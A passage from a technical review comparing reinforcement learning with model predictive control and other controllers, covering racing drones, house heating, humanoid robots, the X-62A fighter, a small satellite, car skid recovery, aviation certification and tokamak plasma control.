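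In a further test on a more powerful drone, the learned approach completed all 15 laps, with a top speed of 108 kilometres per hour and a peak acceleration of more than 12 g. A policy trained for ten minutes on a workstation also outraced three professional pilots, including two winners of international leagues. The drone had an advantage over the pilots because 36 cameras around the arena measured its position almost perfectly and it reacted with less delay.

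### Why learning won the race

Song and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning did better because it found a better solution to the same problem or because it solved a better-formulated one.

To test the first, they trained a policy on the quadratic tracking cost that MPC minimises. The policy followed the planned flight less accurately than MPC did in both simulators, so reinforcement learning was the weaker optimiser. Both controllers matched the optimal lap time of 4.9 seconds in the simple simulator, and both failed in the realistic one.

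They then used the same learning algorithm to train two policies, one to track the planned flight and one to make progress towards the gates. Neither was trained with random variations. In the realistic simulator, the tracking policy failed, while the progress policy passed every gate.

The progress reward at each step is the reduction in the distance to the centre of the next gate, minus a small penalty for rotation. A drone that moves from 5.0 to 4.8 metres away earns just under 0.2. If a gust slows the drone, it continues towards the gate. A tracking controller would fall behind its schedule and must then catch up, possibly by cutting a corner or demanding more thrust than the drone can produce. Contouring control, which follows a path without a schedule, had a success rate between those of the other two methods in all three tests, which supports this explanation.

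The experiment shows that the objective matters, but it does not show that only reinforcement learning can use a better one. Song and colleagues say that classical optimal control cannot optimise the progress reward because the reward is not convex. Reiter and colleagues point out that some MPC methods can handle non-smooth costs by testing many random input sequences in a simulator, although these methods become inefficient with long horizons or many inputs. Running such a planner on the progress reward would separate the effect of the objective from that of learning. The policy in the main comparison could also train with random variations in drag and thrust, while both MPC controllers planned with one fixed model.

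In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues, some of them Song's co-authors, described another champion-level racing drone based on reinforcement learning. According to Kunapuli and colleagues, a consensus was emerging by 2025 that reinforcement learning was the state of the art for agile quadrotor flight, partly because it needs less computation in flight than MPC.

### Heating a house

Building control is a better test of how well controllers keep within limits, because researchers can measure how far and for how long the temperature leaves its bounds. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) compares MPC with two standard model-free methods, SAC and DDPG, on a detailed simulation of a house in Brussels. A heat pump warms the house through the floor, and the controller sets the pump's power every 15 minutes. The permitted temperature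 range is narrower when the family is at home.

MPC used a simple thermal model with five temperatures, fitted to two weeks of operating data. Each learned policy trained on 1.2 million simulated steps, equivalent to 34 years of operation. That much training would be impossible in a real house but took 10 to 13 minutes in simulation on a graphics processor.

Each method had two versions. The soft version minimised energy use plus a weight times the constraint violation, and was tested with twelve weights up to 2. The strict version was meant to allow no violation. It used a penalty large enough to act as a hard limit wherever possible for MPC, and an adjustable multiplier with a violation budget of zero for the learners.

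The table shows averages over three two-week test periods. One kelvin-hour of violation is one degree outside the range for an hour.

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC, strict | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, strict | 2.81 | 7.5 |
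| DDPG, strict | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |

At a weight of 2, both learners used 1 to 2% less energy than MPC but had twice the violation, so comparing energy alone would rank them ahead.

Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that weight and formulation affect energy use more than the algorithm does. This holds for the soft controllers, which used nearly the same energy at a weight of 2, but not for the strict ones. In this study, MPC's advantage grew as the limit tightened. Strict SAC used 22% more energy than strict MPC and still had 73% more violation. Raising SAC's weight to 100 brought its violation slightly below that of strict MPC, but with 35% more energy use.

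No strict controller could avoid violations completely, because a test could start with the house outside its temperature range and the house had no cooling. As a result, the learners' multiplier rose to its maximum of 100 in all ten training runs.

Some of MPC's advantage came from better information. It received exact forecasts for the next 24 hours, including the heat given off by the family and their appliances. It also estimated the temperatures of the floor and walls from past measurements. The reinforcement learning agents received weather forecasts for only a few points in the next 12 hours, no forecast of the indoor heat, and no record of earlier temperatures. A policy with a memory might have come closer to MPC's performance.

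An MPC step took about 4 seconds on average, while a step of a trained reinforcement learning policy took about 0.02 milliseconds. In a house where the controller acts every 15 minutes, this difference matters only if the hardware is very cheap.

### Other comparisons

Reiter and colleagues list 17 studies that ran both methods on a practical task, 12 of them only in simulation. The tasks range from cruise control to chemical processes and traffic. The survey finds that most studies with a known model favour MPC. Liebeskind and colleagues summarise further comparisons in buildings. The table combines results from both reviews.

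| Task | Better result | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Power system | MPC | Less than 4% lower cost |
| Thermal energy system | MPC | Less than 4% lower cost |
| Building temperature | MPC | 16% lower cost |
| Household demand response | MPC | Learning achieved 62% of MPC's savings |
| Building energy over a simulated year | MPC, narrowly | Savings of 7.2 to 8.4%, against 7.1% |
| Heating and cooling in an occupied house | Learning, within the margin of error | Savings of 20.9%, against 18.1% |
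| Several linked energy systems, imperfect forecasts | Learning | No figure in either review |

The learner in the occupied house was model-based, so that result is weak evidence about learning without a model. In the study of linked energy systems, the MPC controller used a linear model, and Reiter and colleagues note that it had no protection against model errors. The same was true of a study that favoured learning for an ocean-current turbine. Both studies show that learning can beat an MPC controller that has a poor model, but they leave open whether it would beat one with safety margins for model error.

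The 16% result comes from a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, which used the same simulated house as Liebeskind and colleagues and also included SAC and DDPG. In the Liebeskind study, three years later, the soft versions of these learners used about as much energy as MPC. The two studies did not measure exactly the same thing, but tuning probably explains part of the difference. Liebeskind and colleagues ran a separate search of 128 trials for each learner at each weight, far more tuning than in most comparisons.

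### Using MPC to train a policy

An engineer can also combine the two methods, for example by using MPC to guide a policy only during training. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for a humanoid robot weighing about 35 kilograms in *Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation*. During training, MPC repeatedly planned the motion of the robot's centre of mass, its momentum, its footsteps and the forces under its feet, for 4,096 simulated robots at once. The policy earned rewards for staying close to these plans, and then ran on the real robot without MPC.

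The MPC plans respected two limits on the forces between foot and ground. The friction limit prevents slipping, and the contact wrench cone restricts forces and moments to those a flat foot can exert without slipping or tipping. Plain reinforcement learning and the guided policy both met the friction limit 100% of the time. The guided policy met the contact wrench cone limits more often than plain reinforcement learning did, at 91.8% versus 57.2% along one axis and 94.0% versus 92.0% along the other. MPC enforced the limits only in its own plans, and the policy learned them through rewards, so it could still violate them.

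Guidance also reduced the error in forward speed by 20% and in sideways speed by 15%, while the error in turning speed rose slightly. The researchers report that the guided robots withstood stronger pushes from every direction, but their detailed results for the recommended settings show an improvement in only seven of the eight directions. In the eighth, the strongest push the robots withstood fell from 125 to 100 newtons, although another table in the paper lists 250 newtons for the same direction.

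The benefit depended on how the policy used the plans. The best version compared the robot's motion with several earlier predictions for the same moment and gave more weight to the most recent ones. When the reward covered only the next step of the plan, the forward speed error was 18% higher than without guidance. A planning horizon of 10 steps worked better overall than 30 or 50, and updating the plan 10 times a second worked better than 50 times.

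The study did not test MPC alone, so it shows that MPC can improve a learned policy but not that the improved policy is better than MPC. The robot did push a heavy object, a task on which plain reinforcement learning had stalled in simulation. On hardware, it pushed a 290-kilogram cart.

### Adding a learned correction to MPC

The other option is to keep MPC running and correct it with a learned policy. In *Residual MPC* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025), both run 100 times a second on a 25-kilogram humanoid. The leg motors receive the MPC torque plus a scaled correction from the policy, which is a neural network. The correction is close to zero at the start of training, so the robot already walks about as well as it would with MPC alone.

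Jeon and colleagues compared this hybrid with MPC alone and with an ordinary end-to-end policy, which controls the robot without MPC. All three received the same commands and disturbances, and the hybrid and end-to-end policies were trained with the same rewards. The hybrid could follow a 78% wider range of forward speeds than MPC alone, a 12% wider range of sideways speeds and a 9% wider range of turning speeds. It also walked over uneven ground that was not included in its training, where MPC alone quickly fell because it used a fixed landing time for each foot.

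The end-to-end policy covered a similar range of speeds, but by vibrating its ankles and gliding across the floor. This exploited the simulator's treatment of contact and would probably not have worked on a real robot. The researchers had deliberately kept the rewards simple and gave none for the timing or placement of the feet. Li, Wu and colleagues rewarded their plain policy for a regular gait, and it learned to walk. End-to-end learning therefore needs more detailed rewards than the hybrid does.

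MPC was also at a disadvantage in one test. When the robot turned quickly, its knees collided under MPC but not under the hybrid. The learners were penalized for such collisions, but the MPC problem had no limit on them because adding one would have slowed the solver. The test shows that a learned correction can add a limit that is awkward to write into a planner, but not how well MPC would do with that limit included.

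Training the correction for 1,000 rounds took three to four hours, compared with about 30 minutes for the end-to-end policy, because the computer had to solve thousands of planning problems at every step. Because the network's output comes after the optimisation, the limits in the MPC problem no longer apply to what the motors receive. Near the moment when a foot touched the ground, the correction almost completely opposed the MPC torque. The hardware tests covered forward walking, sideways walking and turning, but not fast turns that might have damaged the robot.

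### What decides the outcome

Model quality explains many of the results. MPC usually outperforms reinforcement learning when the model is accurate and the cost function suits a solver, though often by only a few per cent. It can fail completely when the model is wrong and the controller has no margin for the error, as in the drone race.

A learned policy can also fail if it was trained on a wrong model. Kunapuli and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator that ignored the motors' response time and maximum output, then tested it with both included. Its average reward was 2.9 out of 15, while a geometric controller tuned in the same simplified simulator scored 12.7. When the simulator used for training and tuning included both motor limits, the policy scored 13.1 and the geometric controller 12.6. Song and colleagues' policy worked on a real drone partly because they had measured the drone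 carefully and simulated its delay during training.

Learning tends to do better on fast, unusual tasks. In another of Kunapuli and colleagues' tests, a drone with an arm had to catch a thrown ball. With two seconds to reach the ball, the learned policy caught 99% of balls and the geometric controller 97%. With 1.1 seconds, the policy caught every ball and the geometric controller only 37%. The geometric controller had less remaining error on steady paths, so the better choice depended on whether the task required speed or precision.

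One result from the Brussels house doesn't fit this pattern. MPC had a fitted model and exact forecasts, and it was clearly ahead in the two cold test periods, but in the third and mildest period SAC offered a better trade-off between energy and comfort at most settings. One possible reason is that MPC planned only 24 hours ahead and gave no value to heat still stored in the house at the end of the plan.

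Differences of a few per cent, and sometimes much larger ones, may come from how the researchers tuned each method. Researchers usually know their own method best and have more reason to improve it than its rival. This is less of a concern for the drone race than for most comparisons, because members of the same laboratory had developed both MPC methods. Still, the contouring controller, unlike the policy, needed an expert to adjust it at the track.

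Results also vary by chance between training runs. Liebeskind and colleagues trained each learner five times with the same settings. For the strict versions of SAC and DDPG, the standard deviation of the violation was almost half its mean, so comparing them on a single training run each could easily have reversed their ranking.

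## What has learned control shown on aircraft, spacecraft and road vehicles?

Learned controllers have flown a fighter jet, turned a satellite in orbit and brought a small car out of skids. In each case, the developers trained the controller in a simulator and then tested it where a failure would do little damage. The jet carried a safety pilot, the satellite had an automatic shutdown, and the car was a tenth of normal size. Such controllers can work on real machines, but there have been too few tests to estimate how often they would fail.

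### The X-62A fighter

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, it began flying with AI agents under Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied agents for the first flights, according to DARPA (2023). DARPA skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more.

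The agents learned air combat in simulators. One ACE team took less than six months to train a new type of neural network for live flight, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The X-62A had made 21 test flights by September 2023, and DefenseScoop (2024) reports that these included nose-to-nose dogfights against a human-piloted F-16.

Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI through an independent switch. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that they never needed to during the dogfights. The aircraft also has safety trips, which disconnect the test software if the aircraft exceeds set limits. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which flew its own agents on the X-62A, considers the trips key to fast testing. Its engineers could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours, because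 the trips protect the aircraft whichever agent is in control.

There is little public evidence about what went wrong. Breaking Defense (2024) cites a DARPA video's claim that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said that asking who won the dogfights did not capture the nuance of the tests. Even if none of the 21 flights had needed an intervention, the true intervention rate could still be as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. Several agents shared those flights, so the evidence about any one of them is weaker still.

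The tasks became harder in later flights. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft in May 2024 while the AI pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the X-62A used no real-world sensors and faced no uncooperative opponents. Tests in April 2026 addressed the first limitation, with AI agents using data from an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The aircraft followed the AI's commands within limits set by the user (Bennet, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*).

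In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. A pilot still sits in the cockpit to monitor the agent, more than three years after the first ACE flights.

### Run-time assurance

Software can do part of the safety pilot's job. In run-time assurance, a program monitors the vehicle while the learned controller is running. It switches to a simpler, verified controller before the vehicle reaches a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the backup controller and the switch between controllers, but not the neural network. The safety filters described earlier intervene less, because they change the learned controller's commands only as much as necessary.

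*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of such a system on the X-62A in September 2024. Whenever the aircraft approached a limit, the system blended the pilot's pitch and roll commands with those of a backup controller. It passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. The pilot was human, so the flights did not test the system with a learned controller.

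*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a learned controller with a safety filter, though only in simulation. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew a simulated X-62A, while the filter kept it away from other aircraft and inside a permitted area. The researchers designed the filter with a simple model of the aircraft and tested it on a more detailed one based on flight data. This is a better test than reusing the simple model, which would not reveal that model's errors.

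A real flight test would probably keep both the monitor and the pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines the hazards of a planned test in which a neural network flies one aircraft in formation with another. A run-time assurance monitor is meant to prevent collisions, and a safety pilot can take over at any time. The plan leaves extra space between the aircraft so that the pilot has time to recover if the software fails.

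### When the monitor must switch

When a car approaches a wall, the monitor has to switch while there is still room to stop. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the car's speed, b the guaranteed braking deceleration, and a the strongest acceleration the learned controller can command.

Suppose the monitor checks the car and leaves the learned controller in charge. It cannot intervene until the next check, and the brakes then take a moment to respond. Let h be the sum of these two delays. In the worst case, the car accelerates throughout, covers vh + ½ah² metres and reaches a speed of v + ah before it starts to brake. The monitor may therefore leave the learned controller in charge only if

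d ≥ vh + ½ah² + (v + ah)²/(2b).

Otherwise it must switch now. Braking is still safe because the condition held at the previous check and allowed for this delay. The car must also satisfy the condition when the learned controller first takes over.

Take the car from earlier sections, which travels at 12 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and the car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the required distance is

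4.8 + 0.24 + 14.52 = 19.6 metres.

The braking distance alone is 12 metres. The table shows how the switching distance changes with the assumptions.

| Situation | Total delay | Guaranteed braking | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitor, dry road | 0.4 s | 6 m/s² | 19.6 m |
| Automatic monitor, road may be wet | 0.4 s | 3 m/s² | 34.1 m |
| Human takeover, dry road | 1.5 s | 6 m/s² | 44.1 m |

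A monitor that cannot detect whether the road is wet must be set for a wet road, so on a dry road it takes control 14.5 metres earlier than necessary. Better knowledge of the brakes and the road would therefore let the learned controller stay in control for longer. Errors in the measured distance or speed require a further margin.

An aircraft cannot stop, so its backup must be a manoeuvre it can continue safely, such as flying in a circle. At 550 miles per hour, a level turn at three times the force of gravity has a radius of about 2.2 kilometres. If the aircraft is flying straight at a boundary and needs a second to roll into the turn, the monitor has to switch to the backup about 2.4 kilometres before the boundary. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* presents a general version of this check, which works like the predictive filters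 described earlier.

### The InnoCube satellite

InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite that the University of Würzburg developed with the Technical University of Berlin and launched in January 2025. It turns using three reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other.

In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small neural network to point the satellite in a chosen direction. Once a second, the network receives 39 numbers, including the errors in orientation and rotation speed, and sets the torque of each wheel. They trained it entirely in simulation. The final stage alone took a billion one-second steps, equivalent to 32 years of operation. The simulator varied the satellite's mass distribution, sensor errors and magnetic disturbances so that the network would tolerate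 differences between the model and the real satellite.

The main danger was that a faulty controller would spin the satellite too fast, which could strain its antennas, weaken its radio link and make it harder to point the solar panels at the Sun. The reward function in the final training stage penalised rotation above 10 degrees per second. In orbit, the software capped the torque and speed of each wheel, and an independent monitor called the Safety Cage would have switched the controller off if rotation exceeded 20 degrees per second.

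The monitor was also necessary because the speed caps alone could not have enforced that limit. According to the satellite's specifications, bringing a wheel from rest to its cap turns the satellite at about 12 degrees per second around either of its two wide axes, but about 24 around its long axis.

Run-time assurance is much easier for the InnoCube satellite than for an aircraft, because the satellite needs no backup controller. It has solar panels on all its long sides and generates enough power even while tumbling, so the Safety Cage only has to stop sending commands to the wheels.

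In the first test, on 30 October 2025, the network brought the satellite to within 1 degree of its target on every axis in 114 seconds, then held that orientation for more than four and a half minutes. The network had not yet trained with the tighter limits. After training it further, the researchers ran two series of turns in December and repeated them with the satellite's built-in controller, which uses a fixed formula.

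| Test | Learned, in simulation | Learned, in orbit | Built-in, in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series of seven turns: reached 1 degree | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Series of six varied turns: reached 1 degree | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Average time for the repeated turn | 37 s | 69 s | 71 s, successful turns only |

The learned controller needed almost twice as long in orbit as in simulation. The wheels sometimes failed to respond for up to 20 seconds after being switched on, and at low speeds they could get stuck and then jump. The simulator included neither fault. In one test, the satellite took 132 seconds to settle because a wheel repeatedly failed to respond to commands. The learned controller still reached its target every time, and the Safety Cage never had to intervene.

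The comparison with the built-in controller is weak evidence about which method is better, and Djebko and colleagues say they do not intend a direct performance comparison. The strictest pointing requirement of the original mission was 17 degrees, and the engineers had tuned the built-in controller by hand in simulation without emphasising performance. As in the mismatched drone comparisons in the previous section, one controller was trained for the test and the other was designed for something else.

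The accuracy figures also depend on the satellite's gyroscopes. InnoCube has no star tracker, so the researchers estimated its orientation by adding up the rotation the gyroscopes measured over time. The controller reached the target according to that estimate, but the researchers had no independent measurement of where the satellite was pointing.

Safety and power constraints limited each unsupervised experiment to 15 minutes. This was too short to test the second half of the original design, in which a learned controller uses electromagnets to slow the wheels down again over more than 2,000 seconds. Djebko and colleagues say their next step is to run longer experiments with these electromagnets. An earlier project on the European satellite OPS-SAT planned to let a learned controller adjust a conventional one, but it tested full AI control only in simulation and on the ground.

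In May 2025, before InnoCube's test, the US Naval Research Laboratory used reinforcement learning to control Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station. The laboratory had trained the policy in simulation with varied target positions and mass distributions. Astrobee had to change position as well as orientation, but it was inside a crewed station, while InnoCube was a satellite that nobody could reach.

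### Recovering a car from a skid

For road vehicles, the most relevant limit is often tyre grip. While a tyre grips, steering further produces more sideways force. Beyond a certain angle the tyre slides and the force falls, so a linear model fitted to normal driving is wrong when the driver has lost control.

In *Race to Recovery*, Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) trained a neural network to bring a car out of such skids. They first trained it to race in a simulator, where it learned to take corners fast by drifting, and then to recover from skids on a straight lane. Together, the two stages took 170 million steps of 0.01 seconds each, or about 20 days of driving.

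The car had to stay within 1.1 metres of the centre of the lane. Leaving the lane ended the attempt and gave a reward of −50, while a recovery gave +100. A small penalty for every step encouraged speed. As with the penalty method described earlier, the policy can still break the limit, because ending an attempt does not keep the car in its lane.

The researchers tested each controller in simulation from 294 starting states, each a different combination of speed, heading, rotation rate and sideways slide. A recovery counted only if the car returned to stable, straight driving without leaving the lane.

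| Controller | Recoveries out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Stanley path tracker | 38 |
| MPC | 43 |
| Learned, recovery training only | 94 |
| Learned, racing training only | 95 |
| Learned, racing then recovery | 109 |

The best policy also recovered faster, taking an average of 0.35 seconds from the states that the Stanley controller could handle, compared with Stanley's 0.79. Training on a wider range of skids did not replace the racing experience. Two policies trained this way, but with no prior racing, recovered from 87 and 92 states.

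The figure of 187% more recoveries than Stanley needs some caution, because Stanley could only steer while the car tried to maintain its initial speed, and couldn't use the brakes or throttle to recover. The MPC controller used a simplified tyre model without the interaction between sideways grip and braking or acceleration, because the full model was too slow to optimise in real time. Ilie and colleagues do not claim that their policy would beat the best MPC designed for drifting. The 37% recovery rate means little alone, because the researchers deliberately included states from which no controller could recover.

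They then tested the policy on a real one-tenth-scale car. They fitted 29 parameters of the simulator to data from this car, varied the most uncertain ones during training, and retrained the policy from scratch. In each run, recorded commands put the car into a skid at about 3 to 4 metres per second before the controller took over.

| Starting skid | Learned policy | Stanley |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 of 30 runs recovered | 21 of 30 |
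| Medium | 28 of 29 | 4 of 30 |
| Hard | 15 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The policy's advantage over Stanley is too large to be chance. It recovered in all 30 runs, but a policy with a failure rate of about 10% could do the same. The researchers did not test MPC on the car. They used plastic tyre covers on a smooth floor and measured the car's position with external cameras. A full-size car would have to estimate its sideways slide from its own sensors, on a surface whose grip may change from one metre to the next.

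Run-time assurance is hard to apply here. A monitor needs a verified controller to hand over to, but in the hard skid the conventional controller failed every time. The learned policy would itself be the backup. A designer could allow it to act only after the conventional controller had lost control, which would prevent it from interfering with ordinary driving but would not guarantee recovery from the skid.

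### Learned control in cars on sale

Ilie and colleagues describe the stability systems in today's production cars as conventional controllers that brake individual wheels to keep the car from losing grip. These systems are good at preventing skids but are not designed to recover from severe ones. The racing policy therefore addresses a need that these systems don't, but this doesn't mean it is ready for use in production cars.

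Learned control is further along in research cars than in production cars. Ilie and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 in which reinforcement-learning policies controlled full-size cars as they drifted. They also cite a conventional method that made a real vehicle drift through a U-turn to avoid an obstacle, but that method had to compute the path in advance.

Evidence about production cars is harder to interpret, because manufacturers rarely describe control separately from the rest of the driving software. A neural network may recognise a pedestrian or choose a path, while a conventional controller turns that path into steering and braking. For example, Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its driving software described a single neural network, trained on video clips, for driving on city streets. The description leaves out how the car turns the network's output into steering angles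 and brake pressure, and which conventional limits remain in force. The widespread use of such software is therefore weak evidence that learned low-level control can keep the state within a limit.

### What aviation authorities accept

As of late 2026, there is no established route for certifying a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning, although aviation authorities have guidance for some uses of machine learning. Conventional certification breaks down what a system must do into detailed requirements and checks that the software meets them. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, notes that this approach is difficult to apply to learned systems, whose behaviour depends on their training data.

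| Document | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | Run-time assurance for aircraft with complex functions | Published standard, revised in 2021 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Machine learning that assists or works with people | Guidance since March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation | Proposal; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
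| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposal from November 2025 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Development and certification of aircraft equipment with machine learning | Draft; target date 31 December 2026 |

ASTM F3269 is the standard that best fits the systems in this section. It describes how a trusted monitor and backup can limit the behaviour of a function that is too complex to verify by conventional means. The standard is not an approval of any particular aircraft, so an applicant still has to convince the aviation authority that the monitor switches in time and the backup works.

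EASA's guidance depends on how much the AI does without a person. At Level 1 the AI assists people, and at Level 2 it may act automatically under human supervision. An agent flying the X-62A under a safety pilot would roughly fit Level 2. Level 3 covers systems with little or no human intervention, such as a pilotless aircraft. The published Issue 2 covers Levels 1 and 2. Only the proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) describes as an exploration, addresses Level 3 and reinforcement learning.

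The proposed specifications are narrower. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from recorded data, and leave reinforcement learning for a later extension (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

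ED-324 and ARP6983 are the European and American names for the same planned standard. The two standards bodies writing it, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), aimed to publish it in June 2026. A public consultation on the draft ran until mid-September 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development and calls it the first international one of its kind. The working group's page at EUROCAE gives the end of 2026 as the target date.

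Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos argue that existing rules provide no adequate way to show compliance for reinforcement learning in air transport, and propose requirements of their own. Until authorities adopt such requirements, developers can test learned controllers on experimental aircraft, where a safety pilot provides much of the protection. It is harder to rely on a pilot in this way in routine service. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and asks applicants to show that the person's role is realistic in abnormal situations. The human takeover in the car example required 1.5 seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 550 miles per hour would travel about 370 metres.

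## What has learned control shown in fusion, cooling, power grids and insulin delivery?

Reinforcement learning has controlled real fusion plasmas for up to a few seconds at a time, and it has run cooling systems in commercial buildings during live tests. It has also set insulin doses for a small group of hospital patients, but the automated pumps now sold use other methods. Most of the evidence for power grids comes from simulation.

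### Holding a plasma in place

A tokamak is a fusion device that uses magnetic coils to confine a hot plasma in a ring-shaped chamber. The coils are hard to coordinate because each one affects the whole plasma and induces currents in the metal vessel. The plasma's response depends on its internal temperature and pressure, which sensors rarely measure in real time. Tall plasmas perform better than round ones, but if they shift slightly up or down, the displacement grows exponentially unless the coils correct it.

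The plasma must stay clear of the wall, and the power supplies can deliver only limited voltage. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* that 95 of 251 recent discharges on their device in China ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Loss of vertical control accounted for 77% of the causes they identified.

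Degrave and colleagues (2022) first showed that deep reinforcement learning could control the shape of a real plasma. They trained a neural network in a simulator, then used it to control the magnetic coils of the Swiss tokamak TCV directly from magnetic measurements. Seo and colleagues (2024) used a learned policy to avoid tearing instabilities on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Higher pressure improves fusion performance but can cause these instabilities, which break up the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma. The policy adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape to keep the pressure high and the predicted risk of tearing low. A neural network predicted that risk, so the policy's ability to avoid tearing depended on the network's accuracy.

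### Shape control on DIII-D

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, replaced DIII-D's usual shape controller with a learned one. The usual controller estimates the plasma's boundary from magnetic measurements, then corrects shape errors with PID control, which responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The learned policy turns the raw measurements into commands for 18 coils every 250 microseconds, without first estimating the boundary.

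Training took less than a day on a small computer cluster and used about 500,000 simulated steps of one millisecond, or a little over eight minutes of plasma. On the real machine, the policy took over mid-discharge, usually after other researchers had finished their experiments. A separate vertical controller, running five times as fast, could stay on as a backup. In one discharge, the operators switched this backup off partway through, and control quality did not change.

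In the same discharge, the policy kept the plasma's centre on target, but the outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. The plasma expanded because it received more heat than in the reference case and the policy used 15% less total coil current. The training reward depended on the distance from a target shape and had no separate term for the gap to the wall.

Subbotin and colleagues then changed how the simulator treated temperature and pressure during training. Over 11 discharges with the new policies, the better version usually kept its average shape error below 1.2 centimetres. The policies were less accurate near the X-point, where magnetic field lines cross at the plasma's edge, and its height was typically off by about 4 centimetres. These figures cover only the last 100 milliseconds of each run, so they exclude the moments just after the policy took over.

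### Vertical control on EXL-50U

Xing and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with LQR and the PID controller that normally runs their machine. They designed the LQR controller and trained the policy on a model of one discharge, then tested them in simulation on a model of another. The target height rose by 5 centimetres and came back down within a quarter of a second. The error measure below gives more weight to errors late in the test.

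| Controller | Time to settle within 5 mm | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Typical coil voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 ms | 6.67 | 35.7 V |
| LQR | Never | 96.07 | 37.7 V |
| LQR with integral term | 79 ms | 9.20 | 36.8 V |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 ms | 14.14 | 24.4 V |
| Reinforcement learning with integral term | 19 ms | 3.06 | 30.3 V |

LQR did poorly because the model was slightly wrong for the second discharge, not because of a limit on the state. A fixed gain cannot remove the steady offset that such an error causes. Likewise, a draught that constantly cooled the insulated room by 0.1 degrees an hour would leave it 0.1/0.27 = 0.37 degrees too cold under the regulator. An integral term adds up past errors and keeps increasing the heating until the offset disappears. In the tokamak simulation, adding this standard term removed most of LQR's disadvantage.

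On the real device, the learned policy took over in more than ten discharges and kept the plasma stable in each test window. For seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared 100 milliseconds of reinforcement learning with the preceding 100 milliseconds of PID control. Both usually had average errors of 1 to 5 millimetres, and the learned policy used less coil voltage in all seven. The comparison covers only 0.7 seconds of learned control in total, and PID always went first, so changes in the plasma may explain part of the difference.

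The policy did worse when conditions left the range it had trained for. In one discharge, the plasma current began to fall during the test, and the plasma drifted from its target with growing oscillations. The plasma also moved a great deal after the test window, when the ordinary controller had taken over again. The researchers don't count this motion against the policy, but scoring only the window can't show whether the plasma was already hard to control when the policy stopped.

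Plain LQR also ran on the device, for 0.6 seconds of another discharge, with a typical deviation of 0.62 centimetres. The two discharges differed too much to rank the controllers. Xing and colleagues also cite a method from the Chinese tokamak EAST in which a neural network estimates the plasma's response during the discharge and updates the LQR gains. This method addresses the changing model directly, using learning but not reinforcement learning.

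### Several targets at once

Larger machines will need to control several quantities with the same actuators. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) simulates a plasma on the scale of ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France. Its policy controls the plasma's stored energy and its safety factor, which describes how the magnetic field lines wind around the ring and helps indicate whether the plasma is stable.

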